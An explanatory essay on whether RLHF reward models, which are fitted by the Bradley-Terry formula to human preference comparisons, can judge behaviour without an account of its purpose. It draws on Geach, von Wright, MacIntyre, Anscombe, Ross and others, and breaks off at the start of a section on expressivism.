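# Can a learned reward model judge behaviour without an account of what the behaviour is for?

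## What does a reward model do, and what is the question about purpose?

A reward model is a computer program that takes a piece of behaviour by an AI system and returns one number meant to measure how good that behaviour is. In most current uses the behaviour is a written reply, which the program reads together with the prompt (the request or situation that the reply answers). Developers collect many cases in which a person chose the better of two behaviours, and fit the program to those choices. They then use its scores to train another AI system towards behaviour that scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it from early work on control problems to the release of ChatGPT, which made it widely known.

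Developers resort to comparisons because they often cannot write down what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can see when it has done the job badly, but it is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) says the difficulty arises because "the user only has an implicit understanding of the task objective".

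This method raises a question because, on a view that goes back to Aristotle, calling something good requires some grasp of what it is for. A good knife cuts well, because knives are for cutting. If the same holds of behaviour, then a score learned only from choices, with no statement of what the behaviour was for, either is not a judgement of value or depends on an account of purpose that entered unnoticed. But people regularly tell better from worse without consulting any account of purpose, and it is not obvious why a program fitted to their choices should need one.

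### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a visitor outside a railway station asks an AI assistant how to walk to the post office. In reply A, the assistant tells her to turn right at the next light and walk two blocks. In reply B, it sends her along the river, which takes ten minutes longer, and adds a remark about each bridge. A rater, a person whose job is to compare such replies, reads the prompt and both replies and picks A. The record of that choice (the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply) is one item of preference data.

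The developer now needs a program that gives A a higher number than B, and does the same for all the other recorded pairs as far as possible. The usual starting point, as Lambert describes it, is a language model to which the developer attaches a small output layer that returns a single score. What ties the scores to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first item:

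$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. If the model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that A would win about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

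Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would therefore predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own.

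The last step trains the policy, the system whose behaviour the developer wants to improve, which here is the assistant. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Christiano and colleagues first showed that this could work at scale with simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers did not know how to write a reward by hand. The researchers describe using feedback "to define the task", although the raters had read a short description of each task beforehand.

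### Whose purpose?

Ask what reply A is for, and there are at least four answers, because "purpose" can mean four things.

"Purpose" can mean what the agent intends to bring about. A passer-by who tells the visitor to turn right may want to help her, end the conversation, or steer her past his cousin's café. (Philosophers dispute whether a language model intends anything at all.) "Purpose" can also mean what a practice or a kind of thing is for. Directions are for getting the person who asks to her destination, whatever the speaker intends, just as a knife is for cutting even when it lies in a drawer. The practice requires that directions lead to the asker's destination, and the visitor's prompt specifies that this is the post office. Chow's *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* uses the same errand to explain MacIntyre's point that "ought" normally presupposes a goal.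 You ought to turn right at the next light if you are going to the post office, and perhaps left if you are going somewhere else.

The rater also has a purpose, which is to carry out the comparison as he understands it. He picks A if asked which reply would serve somebody in a hurry, but may well pick B if asked which is more pleasant to read. The designer, in turn, wants the scores for a purpose. A company that sells a map application, for example, might value the reward model as a means to an assistant whose users come back. Training the reward model doesn't optimise for the designer's purpose directly. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that developers train a reward model to predict choices accurately but care about the quality of the resulting policy, and he calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

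All four can differ for a single reply. A swindler may give excellent directions to the street where his accomplice is waiting. A rater may follow his instructions exactly and still reward replies that are useless to the designer. So a claim that a reward model "has to know the purpose" is incomplete unless it specifies whose purpose, and some of the disagreement on this topic arises because people assume different answers.

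### What "assigning value" could amount to

The phrase "can it assign value?" also has several meanings. The weakest is that a reward model can return a number for a given behaviour, which is trivially true because the output layer produces a number for any text, including a string of random letters. It even produces numbers where the raters declined to judge. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data, but the fitted model still scores both clips and so ranks them.

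A more demanding question is whether the score predicts which behaviour people would prefer. The standard test is to withhold some of the recorded comparisons from training and count how often the model's scores match the rater's choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, holds that developers should evaluate a reward model by such tests and by what happens when they use it, and should not read the raw score as an absolute utility. Christiano and colleagues describe the fitted reward as a "preference-predictor".

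Predicting that people will call something good is different from calling it good oneself. The British philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), discusses a newspaper report that a cricketer was "batting on a good wicket". Some of his Oxford contemporaries held that the reporter was using "good" as if in quotation marks, to mean the sort of wicket cricket fans would call good, without commending it himself. Geach thought they were wrong about this example, since someone indifferent to cricket could explain what makes a wicket good without consulting the fans. Still, the word can be used that way, and that use fits a preference-predictor rather well. A score of 2 for reply A might only mean that A is the sort of reply raters would call better than B.

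If the score is to be more than that, it has to amount to a claim that the reply is good, which raises the question of what it is good as. Reply A could be good as directions, as polite English, or as something for a company to have its name on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that raters in practice make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well a reply follows the instructions it was given, rather than judgements of goodness *simpliciter*, that is, of being good full stop. If so, raters do have a particular kind of goodness in mind when they choose, but it is less clear that the score preserves this information. The training formula records that A won, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it does not capture which dimensions of the replies decided the choice or how much each weighed.

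Finally, one can ask whether the judgement is right. Suppose the post office moved last year, and reply A briskly and confidently sends the visitor to an empty building. Raters who have never been to the town prefer A anyway. A reward model fitted to their choices will score A above B and predict other such raters very well, but it will be wrong about which reply gives better directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is false, and that preference data are therefore not ground truth in the way that the labels of a mathematical dataset are.

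One person might say that reward models obviously assign value, meaning that they produce numbers or predictions. Another might deny it because a score doesn't specify what a reply is good as. These two claims don't contradict each other. Most of what is interesting about purpose concerns the last two questions.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who think that judging behaviour requires a purpose may hold any of three positions.

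1. **The prior-account claim.** An account of purpose must be available before, and apart from, any judgement of value.
2. **The implicit-background claim.** Every judgement of value relies on some standard, which need not be stated.
3. **The purpose claim.** The standard must concern what the behaviour is for, and not a duty, a right or a feeling.

The prior-account claim is the most ambitious. Geach comes close to it when he says that a person who does not know what hygrometers are for (they measure humidity) does not really know what "good hygrometer" means, and only knows how to find out. MacIntyre makes a historical version of the claim about morality as a whole. According to the summary in the University of Edinburgh's *Formation, Fragmentation, and the University* (2026), he argues that modern culture kept its moral precepts but dropped the idea of a human end that had made them intelligible,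 so the precepts are no longer coherent. In writing about AI, The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* compares a reasoner without ends to an umpire who understands only the physics of a moving ball and is therefore incompetent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's theory of virtue to language models, asks for "an explicit account" of the human and social goods that a system is to serve. One could accept this demand on designers while doubting that every judgement needs such an account.

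A competent judge who has no account of the purpose apart from his verdicts would count against the prior-account claim. A local who has sent hundreds of strangers to the right door knows in some sense what directions are for, even if he has never put it into words. If he could recognise that purpose independently of his verdicts, he is not a counterexample. But if his whole grasp of it consists in his ability to tell good directions from bad ones, then it did not come before his judging, and he is evidence against the claim.

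The implicit-background claim is much harder to refute, perhaps suspiciously so. An observer can always write down some standard afterwards that fits a steady pattern of choices, and if any such standard counts as the background, the claim is empty. It has content only if changing the background would change the verdict on the same behaviour. For example, reply B loses to reply A when the visitor is in a hurry, but may beat it when she has an afternoon to fill. Evidence against the claim would be a judgement of value that stayed the same under every such change, both to the situation and to the judge's assumptions about which features count.

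A counterexample to the purpose claim would be a verdict that rests on a standard unrelated to what the behaviour is for. Suppose the visitor asks for directions to the house of a woman who has moved to get away from her. Accurate directions would perfectly serve the practice of giving directions, but giving them seems wrong because of what the assistant owes the woman. A defender of the claim can answer that rules of this kind also have a purpose, such as letting people live together safely. Whether that answer always succeeds is part of an open dispute about the word "good" in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay's view that all goodness is relative to ends, and the objection that many uses of "good" in ethics appear not to be relative to anything. Finlay replies that these uses are relative too, and that ordinary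 features of conversation explain why they seem otherwise.

The strongest of the three claims implies the other two. If every judgement depends on a prior account of purpose, then every judgement relies on a standard, and that standard concerns purpose. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. An experiment showing that a reward model relied on some unstated background would support the implicit-background claim, but it would not show that the background concerned purpose, let alone that anyone needed an account of purpose beforehand.

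Unconstrained behaviour, which a judge sees without any task, request, role or situation, is a hard case for all three. A rater given only the words "turn right at the next light and go on for two blocks" cannot tell whether they answer a question about the post office, come from a driving lesson, or are a line in a play. A clip of a robot upside down in mid-air shows a success if the task was a backflip and a failure if the task was to walk. The behaviour may have had a purpose that the judge does not see. The judge still has some background without the prompt, and may guess the rest. Anyone who speaks English can see that the words about the light look like directions, and a reward model still has what it learned about replies in general from its training comparisons.

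## Does "good" always mean good of a kind that has a purpose?

The best-known argument that nothing is good without being good *as* something is Geach's, and it starts from grammar. "This is a red book" splits into two independent claims, that the thing is a book and that it is red. "This is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, then since every flea is an animal, a big flea would be a big animal. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive. The meaning of an attributive adjective depends on the noun it goes with, and he claims that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

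Geach tests "good" on a car in the distance. One observer can see that the object is red but not what it is, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, so together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't combine separate observations in this way to learn that it is a good car, because somebody has to judge it as a car. Geach also compares "bad" with "forged". A forged banknote isn't a banknote, and likewise nobody can infer that bad food supports life from the fact that food does. When a speaker calls something good without using a noun, the context has to supply one, because "there is no such thing as being just good or bad".

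Geach argues that "good" has a single meaning even though the standard it sets varies with the noun. He compares it to "the square of". You square 2 by doubling it and 3 by tripling it, but "the square of" means the same thing in both cases. It gives a definite result once somebody supplies a number, just as "good" gives a definite standard once somebody supplies a kind. If he is right, asking how good a reply is without saying "as what" is like asking for a square without giving a number. The directions to the post office could be excellent as directions and clumsy as English prose, and there need not be any further fact about how good they are overall.

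### Is anything just plain good?

Geach's opponents accept that "good" is often attributive but deny that it always is. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, one of his targets, had himself said in 1930 that it often is, in nearly the same terms. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), gives the example of a nuclear missile. Someone can think the missile bad, indeed evil, while admitting that it is an excellent missile. It isn't bad as a missile or as a weapon. It is also an artefact, but that noun is either too empty to set a standard or sets a standard of efficiency, by which the missile is good. So "bad" does not seem to be attributive here.

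Pigden can also explain the result of the car test. If "good" and "bad" have two uses, placing them directly before a noun signals the attributive one. Someone who thinks that an object is bad, and that it is a missile, avoids calling it "a bad missile" because that would suggest it misfires. He also rejects the claim that the free-standing use is philosophers' jargon. *1066 and All That*, a parody of school history books, distinguishes Good Kings from Good Men (a king could easily be one without the other) and also describes various persons and acts of Parliament as Good Things.

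Geach also objected that if the two uses were unrelated, "good" would be a pun, and it would be a strange coincidence that the Greek word Aristotle used has the same two meanings. Pigden replies that the idea of meeting requirements connects them. A good X is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are supposed to be or do. Something is plain good if it is or does what *things* are supposed to be or do, and the context usually indicates whose requirements count. A man who exclaims "Good!" when he hears that a professional rival is dead means that the news suits him. The requirements belong to nobody in particular only in the sense of "good" that interested the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Pigden doubts that such requirements exist, and concludes that value judgements in Moore's sense are meaningful but untrue.

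This defence of plain goodness therefore gives little support to the idea that behaviour can be judged without a standard. Every use of "good" that Pigden thinks could produce a true statement relies on some standard, even when no noun supplies it. He and Geach disagree about grammar, but both positions are consistent with the implicit-background claim. Moore's kind of goodness would be the exception, because the requirement would lie in the property itself and the judge wouldn't have to supply it.

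Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, try to reach Geach's conclusion without assuming that "good" is always attributive. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that there is a property of being simply good, and reason as follows:

1. If the property exists, people can think about it.
2. If they can think about it, they can express it with a sentence such as "Pleasure is good".
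3. If "good" can express it there, "good" can also express it before a noun, as in "a good sensation".
4. But "good" before a noun never expresses it.

It follows that there is no such property. The support for the fourth premise is that people don't accept certain inferences as valid. If the inquisitor Torquemada was a good torturer and also a chess player, nobody would conclude that he was a good chess player. Yet if "good" could mean simply good in such sentences, the inference should be valid on some reading, just as a red car that is also a gift is a red gift. "Famous" does allow such a reading, since one can call the tennis player Roger Federer a famous chess player and add that he isn't famous for his chess. By contrast, "a good chess player, but not good as a chess player" sounds like a contradiction.

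The third premise seems to be the weak one. It says that if "good" had a plain sense, that sense could appear before a noun, and its main support is that other adjectives behave this way. But Pigden's explanation of the missile predicts the absence of the plain sense before nouns that Almotahari and Hosein report. If a following noun always brings out the attributive use, the plain sense could exist and never appear there. It would be odd, though not obviously impossible, for "good" to differ from "famous" in this way, so the argument makes plain goodness harder to defend but does not refute it.

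Defenders of plain goodness could also coin a word for it. Almotahari and Hosein quote Richard Arneson, who asks what would stop a moral theorist from inventing the concept he needs, as Einstein did in physics. They answer that physicists needed a new name for the Higgs boson because nobody meets one in ordinary life, whereas ordinary people are supposed to notice plain goodness and act on it all the time. They think it would be bizarre if nobody had ever found a word for it. But they also admit that they have no fully satisfying account of what people mean by "The situation in Benghazi was not good", which is a considerable gap in a theory about the word "good".

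Arneson and others have a fallback that matters more for judging behaviour. Even without plain goodness, we can rank outcomes by how good they are *for people*, adding up the benefits and harms to everyone affected. Almotahari and Hosein grant this for the sake of argument, and dispute only whether such a ranking has the authority over action that plain goodness was meant to have. The ranking does rely on a standard, which is benefit to those affected, but what benefits them can differ from what the behaviour was for. If the detour along the river happens to keep the visitor away from a collapsing wall, reply B does her more good than reply A, but it is still the worse answer for somebody who wanted the quickest way to the post office.

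### From kinds to purposes

Even if Geach is right that goodness is always goodness of a kind, it doesn't follow that the kind must have a purpose. "Big" depends on its noun just as "good" does, but we can pick out a big flea by knowing how large fleas usually are, without knowing what fleas are for. To get from kinds to purposes, we need the further premise that a kind sets a standard of goodness only through what its members are for. Geach's hygrometer example makes this premise feel natural, but he doesn't argue for it in general.

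In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright states the premise exactly for one class of cases. He calls a purpose "essentially associated" with a kind if nothing can belong to the kind without being able to serve that purpose. For example, nothing is a hammer unless someone can drive nails with it. A knife with a thick, heavy handle may be good *as* a hammer, but it is not a good hammer, and driving nails well doesn't make it a good knife. Hammers and knives are functional kinds, meaning that their definitions include what their members are for, so calling something a good hammer presupposes a purpose that hammers serve. But von Wright makes this claim about instrumental goodness, which is only one of several forms he distinguishes. Another is being good at an activity, such as playing chess.

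Even for a functional kind, the purpose alone may not settle which of two things is better. Von Wright imagines a man carving meat who prefers the sharper of two knives because he wants smooth slices. Sharpness would be no particular advantage if he were cutting open the pages of a book. Von Wright separates what the man wants to do from how he wants to do it, and calls the latter the subjective setting of the purpose. "This knife is better than that one" makes sense only within some such setting.

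The same is true of directions. Both replies in the post-office example lead the visitor to the right door, so if the purpose of directions is only to get people to their destinations, it doesn't favour either reply. The rater prefers Reply A on the assumption that the visitor wants to get there quickly. Requiring a judge to know the purpose is therefore asking too little if "purpose" means only the end and not the manner of reaching it.

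Von Wright thinks the verdict is true or false once the setting is fixed. For a man who wants smooth slices, smoother slices are better by definition, but whether the sharper knife produces them is a causal question, and he may be mistaken about it. A man who prefers a knife because it belonged to his grandfather is only expressing a liking, so he has made no judgement that could be wrong. Von Wright adds that the two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a pleasant handle may or may not help a person cut better. Similarly, a record that a rater chose reply A over reply B doesn't show whether the rater made a judgement that could be wrong or only expressed a liking.

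The bridging premise looks much less secure for things other than tools. The requirements in Pigden's definition can come from a function, a role, a convention, somebody's wishes or morality, and they can be part of the noun's meaning or come from outside it. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who revived Geach's argument in *Normativity* (2008), uses a similarly broad notion. She calls a kind *goodness-fixing* if being a member of that kind itself sets the standard for being a good one. Toasters are such a kind and pebbles are not. The standard for toasters comes from what they are for, but her definition doesn't require every standard to come from a purpose. So although being good of a functional kind depends on purpose, being good of a kind may not always do so.

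### Watches, farmers and human beings

MacIntyre argues that functional kinds are far more common than modern philosophers think. In chapter 5 of *After Virtue* (1981), he attacks the doctrine that no conclusion about value follows from purely factual premises. If a watch keeps time badly and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. If a man gets a better yield per acre than any other farmer in the district, has the best programme of soil renewal and wins every first prize with his dairy herd, it follows that he is a good farmer. He argues that these inferences are valid because we define watches and farmers by what we characteristically expect of them, so the test for being a watch is not independent of the test for being a good one.

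He then extends the point. In the tradition that runs from Aristotle through the Middle Ages, "man" was a functional concept too, related to "good man" as "watch" is to "good watch". To call anything good, persons and actions included, was to suppose that things of its type have some given purpose or function. (MacIntyre thinks that moral language after the loss of this assumption works largely as an expression of preference, a view of such language known as emotivism.)

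This idea comes from an argument near the beginning of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observes that a carpenter and a shoemaker have functions, as do the eye, the hand and the foot, and he asks whether a human being has none. He concludes that humans do have a function, which is activity guided by reason. A good human being is then one who does this well, as a good harpist is one who plays the harp well.

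Pigden thinks the analogy fails for both occupations and body parts. To understand the word "cobbler" you must know that cobblers are supposed to mend shoes, but you can understand "human being" without believing that human beings are supposed to do anything. Eyes and hands have functions because of what they contribute to the body, and people aren't parts of a larger body. People would have a function if somebody had made them for a purpose, as Aquinas and Geach believed God did. Pigden doesn't think natural selection can take the maker's place. A standard based on natural selection may count against a man who bites everyone he meets, but it is a weak test of goodness, since Stalin passed it. Geach concedes in his paper that getting from "man" to "good man" involves "much more difficulty" than the same step with knives, though he believes the difficulty can be overcome.

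MacIntyre has a reply that doesn't depend on Aristotle's biology. He says the functional use of "man" is older than Aristotle and grew out of social life, where being a man meant filling a set of roles, such as family member, citizen, soldier or servant of God, each with its own purpose. On his account, "man" stops being a functional concept only when people think of the individual as prior to all roles. Many modern moral philosophers think of the individual this way, and the review of *After Virtue* in The New York Review of Books describes the resulting belief that nobody can give a functional account of man.

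Roles supply standards, but they don't guarantee that the standards are right or that anyone has reason to care about them. Pigden gives the example of fathers. If a good father is a man who meets his society's requirements for fathers, then whether someone is a good father is a plain fact, but a man who cares nothing for those requirements may ask why he should bother. People can also reject a requirement outright. Cecil Rhodes thought Captain Jameson was a good man because of his ruthless zeal for the British Empire, and anyone who thinks such zeal isn't a virtue will disagree without misunderstanding the word "man".

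R. M. Hare's 1957 reply to Geach relies on this link between goodness and motivation. Geach had said that "good" describes things and doesn't in itself recommend them, so one can call someone a good burglar without approving of him. But he had also said that, normally and other things being equal, a person who wants an A will choose an A he thinks good. Hare argued that if the word regularly guides choice in this way, it must be at least partly prescriptive. Pigden defends the descriptive view by restricting the link to people who share the requirements by which the A is judged. A murderer might choose a bad breadknife because it makes a better weapon, while knowing that it is a bad breadknife. If Pigden is right, the descriptive reading survives Hare's objection, but a reply's high score as a K gives a developer a reason to train an assistant towards such replies only if the developer also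 wants what Ks are supposed to provide.

An AI assistant, unlike a human being, is built for a purpose, so Pigden's objection to the idea of a human function doesn't apply to it. Its makers' purposes can give meaning to "a good assistant", but not yet to "good behaviour", just as the concept of a watch doesn't determine what counts as a good movement of a piece of metal.

### Is "behaviour" a kind with a standard?

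Von Wright uses acts as his example of things that cannot be good of their kind. "A good knife" means something that is good as a knife, but he holds that "a good act" does not mean something that is good as an act, because he can find no excellence that belongs to acts simply as acts, or to habits simply as habits. He repeats this in *Good and Action*, a later chapter of the same book, and adds that acts can still share in several forms of goodness. For example, an act can be a skilful performance. On his view there can be plenty of good acts, but we cannot work out what their goodness consists in from the word "act".

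Geach agrees about some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", which he says are too empty to carry a standard. The murder of Caesar was bad for him as a living organism, good as the fate of someone who hoped to be worshipped as a god, and either good or bad as an act of the murderers. But it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good *event*, unless a special context gives the word more content. Geach does not think that "human act" is empty in this way. A person can be indifferent to chess, and so to whether a move is a good one, but nobody can avoid choosing how to act, so a judgement that some way of acting is bad matters to everyone. This explains why people would care about the standard, but not what the standard is, and Geach says he will not try to spell it out.

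He does point out, however, that although a chess move is a human act, a good chess move is not for that reason a good human act. The same must hold for directions. When the visitor asks the way to the house of a woman who moved away to escape her, an accurate answer is good as directions and bad as an act. Both judgements are true of the same words, but a reward model returns only one number for them. The rater or the developer therefore has to decide which kind of goodness takes precedence, and the meanings of "directions" and "act" don't determine that choice.

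Von Wright's condition for a functional kind is that something can fail to belong to it because it is useless for a certain purpose. Directions meet this condition, since "Wednesday is a sort of soup" couldn't guide anyone anywhere and so doesn't count as directions, even bad ones. The phrase "reply to a request for directions" therefore determines quite a lot about how to judge a reply before anyone mentions the post office. Accuracy counts in the reply's favour, ambiguity about which turning to take counts against it, and rhyme doesn't matter. The phrase leaves the manner open, as the two routes show, but a judge who has it knows roughly what to look for.

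The word "behaviour" excludes nothing in this way. Humming, falling over and reciting the alphabet backwards are all behaviour, however pointless they are. The word "reply" lies somewhere in between. Words that respond to nothing are not a reply, so relevance seems to count, but there is little else by which to judge both an answer to an insult and an answer to an examination question.

Almotahari and Hosein apply a similar test to very general nouns. It is easy to understand being famous as a tennis player, and Pete Sampras was more famous in that way than the novelist David Foster Wallace. Being famous *as an object* hardly makes sense, and in so far as it does, no object is more famous in that way than any other. They argue that "good possible world" and "good state of affairs" have the same problem, so neither can provide a ranking. "Behaviour" is less general than "state of affairs",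 but it seems to have this problem too. Nobody can say whether a backflip or a steady walk is better *as behaviour*. A reward model that has seen only the two clips will still rank them. Since the kind "behaviour" provides no ranking, the order must come from something else, presumably whatever the model's training comparisons rewarded.

The ordinary phrase "good behaviour" is an obvious objection, but it relies on a setting to supply the standard. When parents praise children for good behaviour, or prisons release people early for it, the standard comes from the home or the prison, much as Geach allows a special context to fill out "event". Without a setting, it is unclear whether shouting is good behaviour, since it is bad in a library and fine at a football match. The idiom therefore supports the implicit-background claim. It fits the purpose claim less well, because a prison's standard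 consists mostly of prohibitions. A prisoner who sleeps every afternoon is behaving well by that standard, and the governor can know this without knowing what the sleeping is for. If the prohibitions have a purpose, it is the purpose of the prison's rules and not of anything the prisoner did.

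## Can an action be judged without knowing what it is for?

The word "behaviour" is too general to supply a standard, but judges usually have a more specific description, such as giving directions, breaking a promise or carving a joint. Each of these suggests what would count as doing it well or badly. People who think that judging requires a purpose can reply that we have to know which action we are judging, and perhaps we can't know that without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

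### One movement, many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the water supply of a house and, because the water contains poison, poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe treats these as four descriptions of one action.

Some of the descriptions come from the man's own reasons. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping water, and if we ask why he is doing that, he says he is replenishing the supply. Each answer redescribes the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an action is therefore intentional only "under a description". When Oedipus struck a man without knowing it was his father, the blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but not under the description "striking his father".

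Our judgement of an action can change with how it is described. Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action* gives four descriptions of what the man is doing in a version of the case: putting water in a well, supplying a house, poisoning people, and killing Nazis. He seems helpful, then villainous, and then perhaps heroic, though a film of his arm would look the same under every description.

The example makes it very plausible that a judge needs some description of the action. But the agent's purpose doesn't supply every description that matters. A man can be "poisoning the household" without knowing that the water he pumps is poisoned. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* suggests deciding whether to blame him by asking whether he knew, or should have known, that this description applied. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but doesn't care, and pumps only to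 do his job and earn his wages. An innocent workman has the same purpose. Most of us would judge the indifferent man far more harshly, because of what he knew and what the water did.

Anscombe also recognises reasons that are not purposes. A man who explains a killing by saying "He killed my brother" gives a past event as his reason, and he need not expect the killing to achieve anything further. She also accepts "for no particular reason" as an answer to "Why are you doing that?". So we can understand some actions that aren't for anything beyond themselves.

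### The setting and the history

MacIntyre argues that identifying an action takes more than knowing the agent's immediate intention. In chapter 15 of *After Virtue*, he imagines standing at a bus stop when a young man next to him says, "The name of the common wild duck is *Histrionicus histrionicus histrionicus*." MacIntyre understands the sentence but not what the young man is doing by saying it. The young man might have mistaken him for someone who asked about ducks in the library the day before, he might be following his therapist's advice to practise talking to strangers, or he might be a spy giving a password. MacIntyre concludes that an action is "a moment in a possible or actual history", and that we identify it by finding its place in that history.

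One opponent is Antoine Roquentin, the narrator of Sartre's novel *Nausea*, who thinks that human life consists of separate actions and that storytellers impose an order on them afterwards. MacIntyre asks what actions would look like without that order. The closest example he can find is Samuel Johnson's travel notes from France, which jump from beggars to bad roads to five soldiers, and he thinks that even these read like scattered pieces of a story. The example is suggestive, but Johnson was keeping notes on a journey, so we should expect them to read like parts of one.

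A history includes purposes, and MacIntyre says that lived narratives have "a certain teleological character" because people act with some future in view. But a history also includes other kinds of facts. If the young man has confused MacIntyre with somebody else, his purpose is to answer a question, but we also need to know that he has the wrong person, which was not part of his purpose.

MacIntyre later qualified the connection between action and intelligibility, allowing in *The intelligibility of action* (1986) that some human actions lack intelligibility. He also claims that the performances of machines are "neither intelligible nor unintelligible". If he is right, an AI assistant's reply has no place in a history of the assistant's own. It could still have a place in the history of the visitor who asked the way, and it is an answer because she asked a question.

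### Concepts with a point

The philosopher Julius Kovesi begins with the concepts we use to describe actions. In *Moral Notions* (1967), he argues that we can't understand what a table is without understanding why people need one. They need one because they sit with their knees bent and want a flat surface at a convenient height. Tables can have three legs or four and be made of wood or iron, and Kovesi calls these variable features the *material* elements of the concept. Its *formal* element is whatever explains why we class all these objects together and exclude others.

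Kovesi treats murder in the same way. A murderer may use a knife, a cliff or poison, and no list of methods would be complete. The formal element is that someone intentionally takes an innocent life for personal gain or satisfaction. Hume had claimed that we can find no fact in a wilful murder that we could call "vice". Kovesi replies that on Hume's terms we couldn't find the murder either. We could observe only a man pushing a length of sharp steel into the space that another man occupies. Kovesi argues that people already had a reason to group these facts together when they formed the concept, so they don't first collect neutral facts and then add an evaluation.

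This gives the concept a purpose, which may differ from the purpose of the action. In Kovesi's example of an inadvertent act, a man reaches for the salt and knocks over a teapot that nobody could have expected him to notice. We have the concept of inadvertence because we need to excuse people for some of the things they cause. But the man had no purpose in knocking over the teapot, which is partly why we excuse him. Murder, as Kovesi defines it, does include the agent's aim. So his theory supports the implicit-background claim, but it supports the purpose claim only for some concepts, unless we count the purpose of the people who formed the concept.

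That purpose is also unclear in the moral case. *Kovesi's Moral Point of View* points out that Kovesi thinks we form concepts from a point of view that expresses our purpose, yet he refuses to explain what the moral point of view is. Blaming and excusing are plausible candidates for the purpose, but we would still need to know which acts to blame.

### Duties and rights

W. D. Ross offers the clearest way to judge an act without asking what it is for. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he lists several basic duties, including keeping promises, repaying kindnesses, making up for past wrongs and not harming others. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it counts for or against an act, but a weightier duty can override it. Suppose keeping my promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thinks I should obviously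 keep it, because the promise matters as something I made, and not just for what keeping it would achieve.

Ross also distinguishes whether an act is right from whether doing it from a certain motive is morally good. If I repay a debt only to humiliate my creditor, I do the right thing for a bad reason. To judge whether I met my obligation, somebody needs to know about the loan, the sum and the date, but not my motive.

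A defender of the purpose claim might reply that a promise includes an end, but that end only tells us what counts as keeping the promise. Ross himself holds that if I have promised to return a book, my duty is to get it to my friend, and I haven't done my duty if I post it carelessly and it gets lost. I have that duty whether my friend wants the book for reading or for propping up a table.

Rights are a similar case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes them as *side constraints*, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. The right not to be killed, as a side constraint, forbids me to kill one innocent person even to stop somebody else from killing two, whereas a goal of having as few killings as possible would require me to do it. A judge applying the constraint has to know who holds the right and whether they have waived it, but not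 what I hoped to achieve.

According to Kenneth McIntyre's *Practical Reason and Teleology*, MacIntyre thinks philosophers have misunderstood where rights come from, and holds that rights exist only within settled political communities. If so, judging whether someone has violated a right would depend on the community as background, but not on a purpose, since a court can find a violation without asking what it was for.

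Someone could reply that rules about promises have a purpose too, since people who can rely on promises can make plans together. John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. A baseball umpire who calls a batter out after three strikes doesn't ask whether a fourth would be better for the game, although the people who wrote the rules might have. Ross would deny that the duty to keep promises rests on the usefulness of promising. Even if he is wrong, someone can judge an action correctly by a rule without thinking about what the rule is for, as the umpire does.

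### Attitudes

Hume thought we could find the vice in a murder only by looking within ourselves, where we would find a feeling of disapproval. Expressivists develop this idea into a theory of moral language. They hold that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than reporting a further fact about it.

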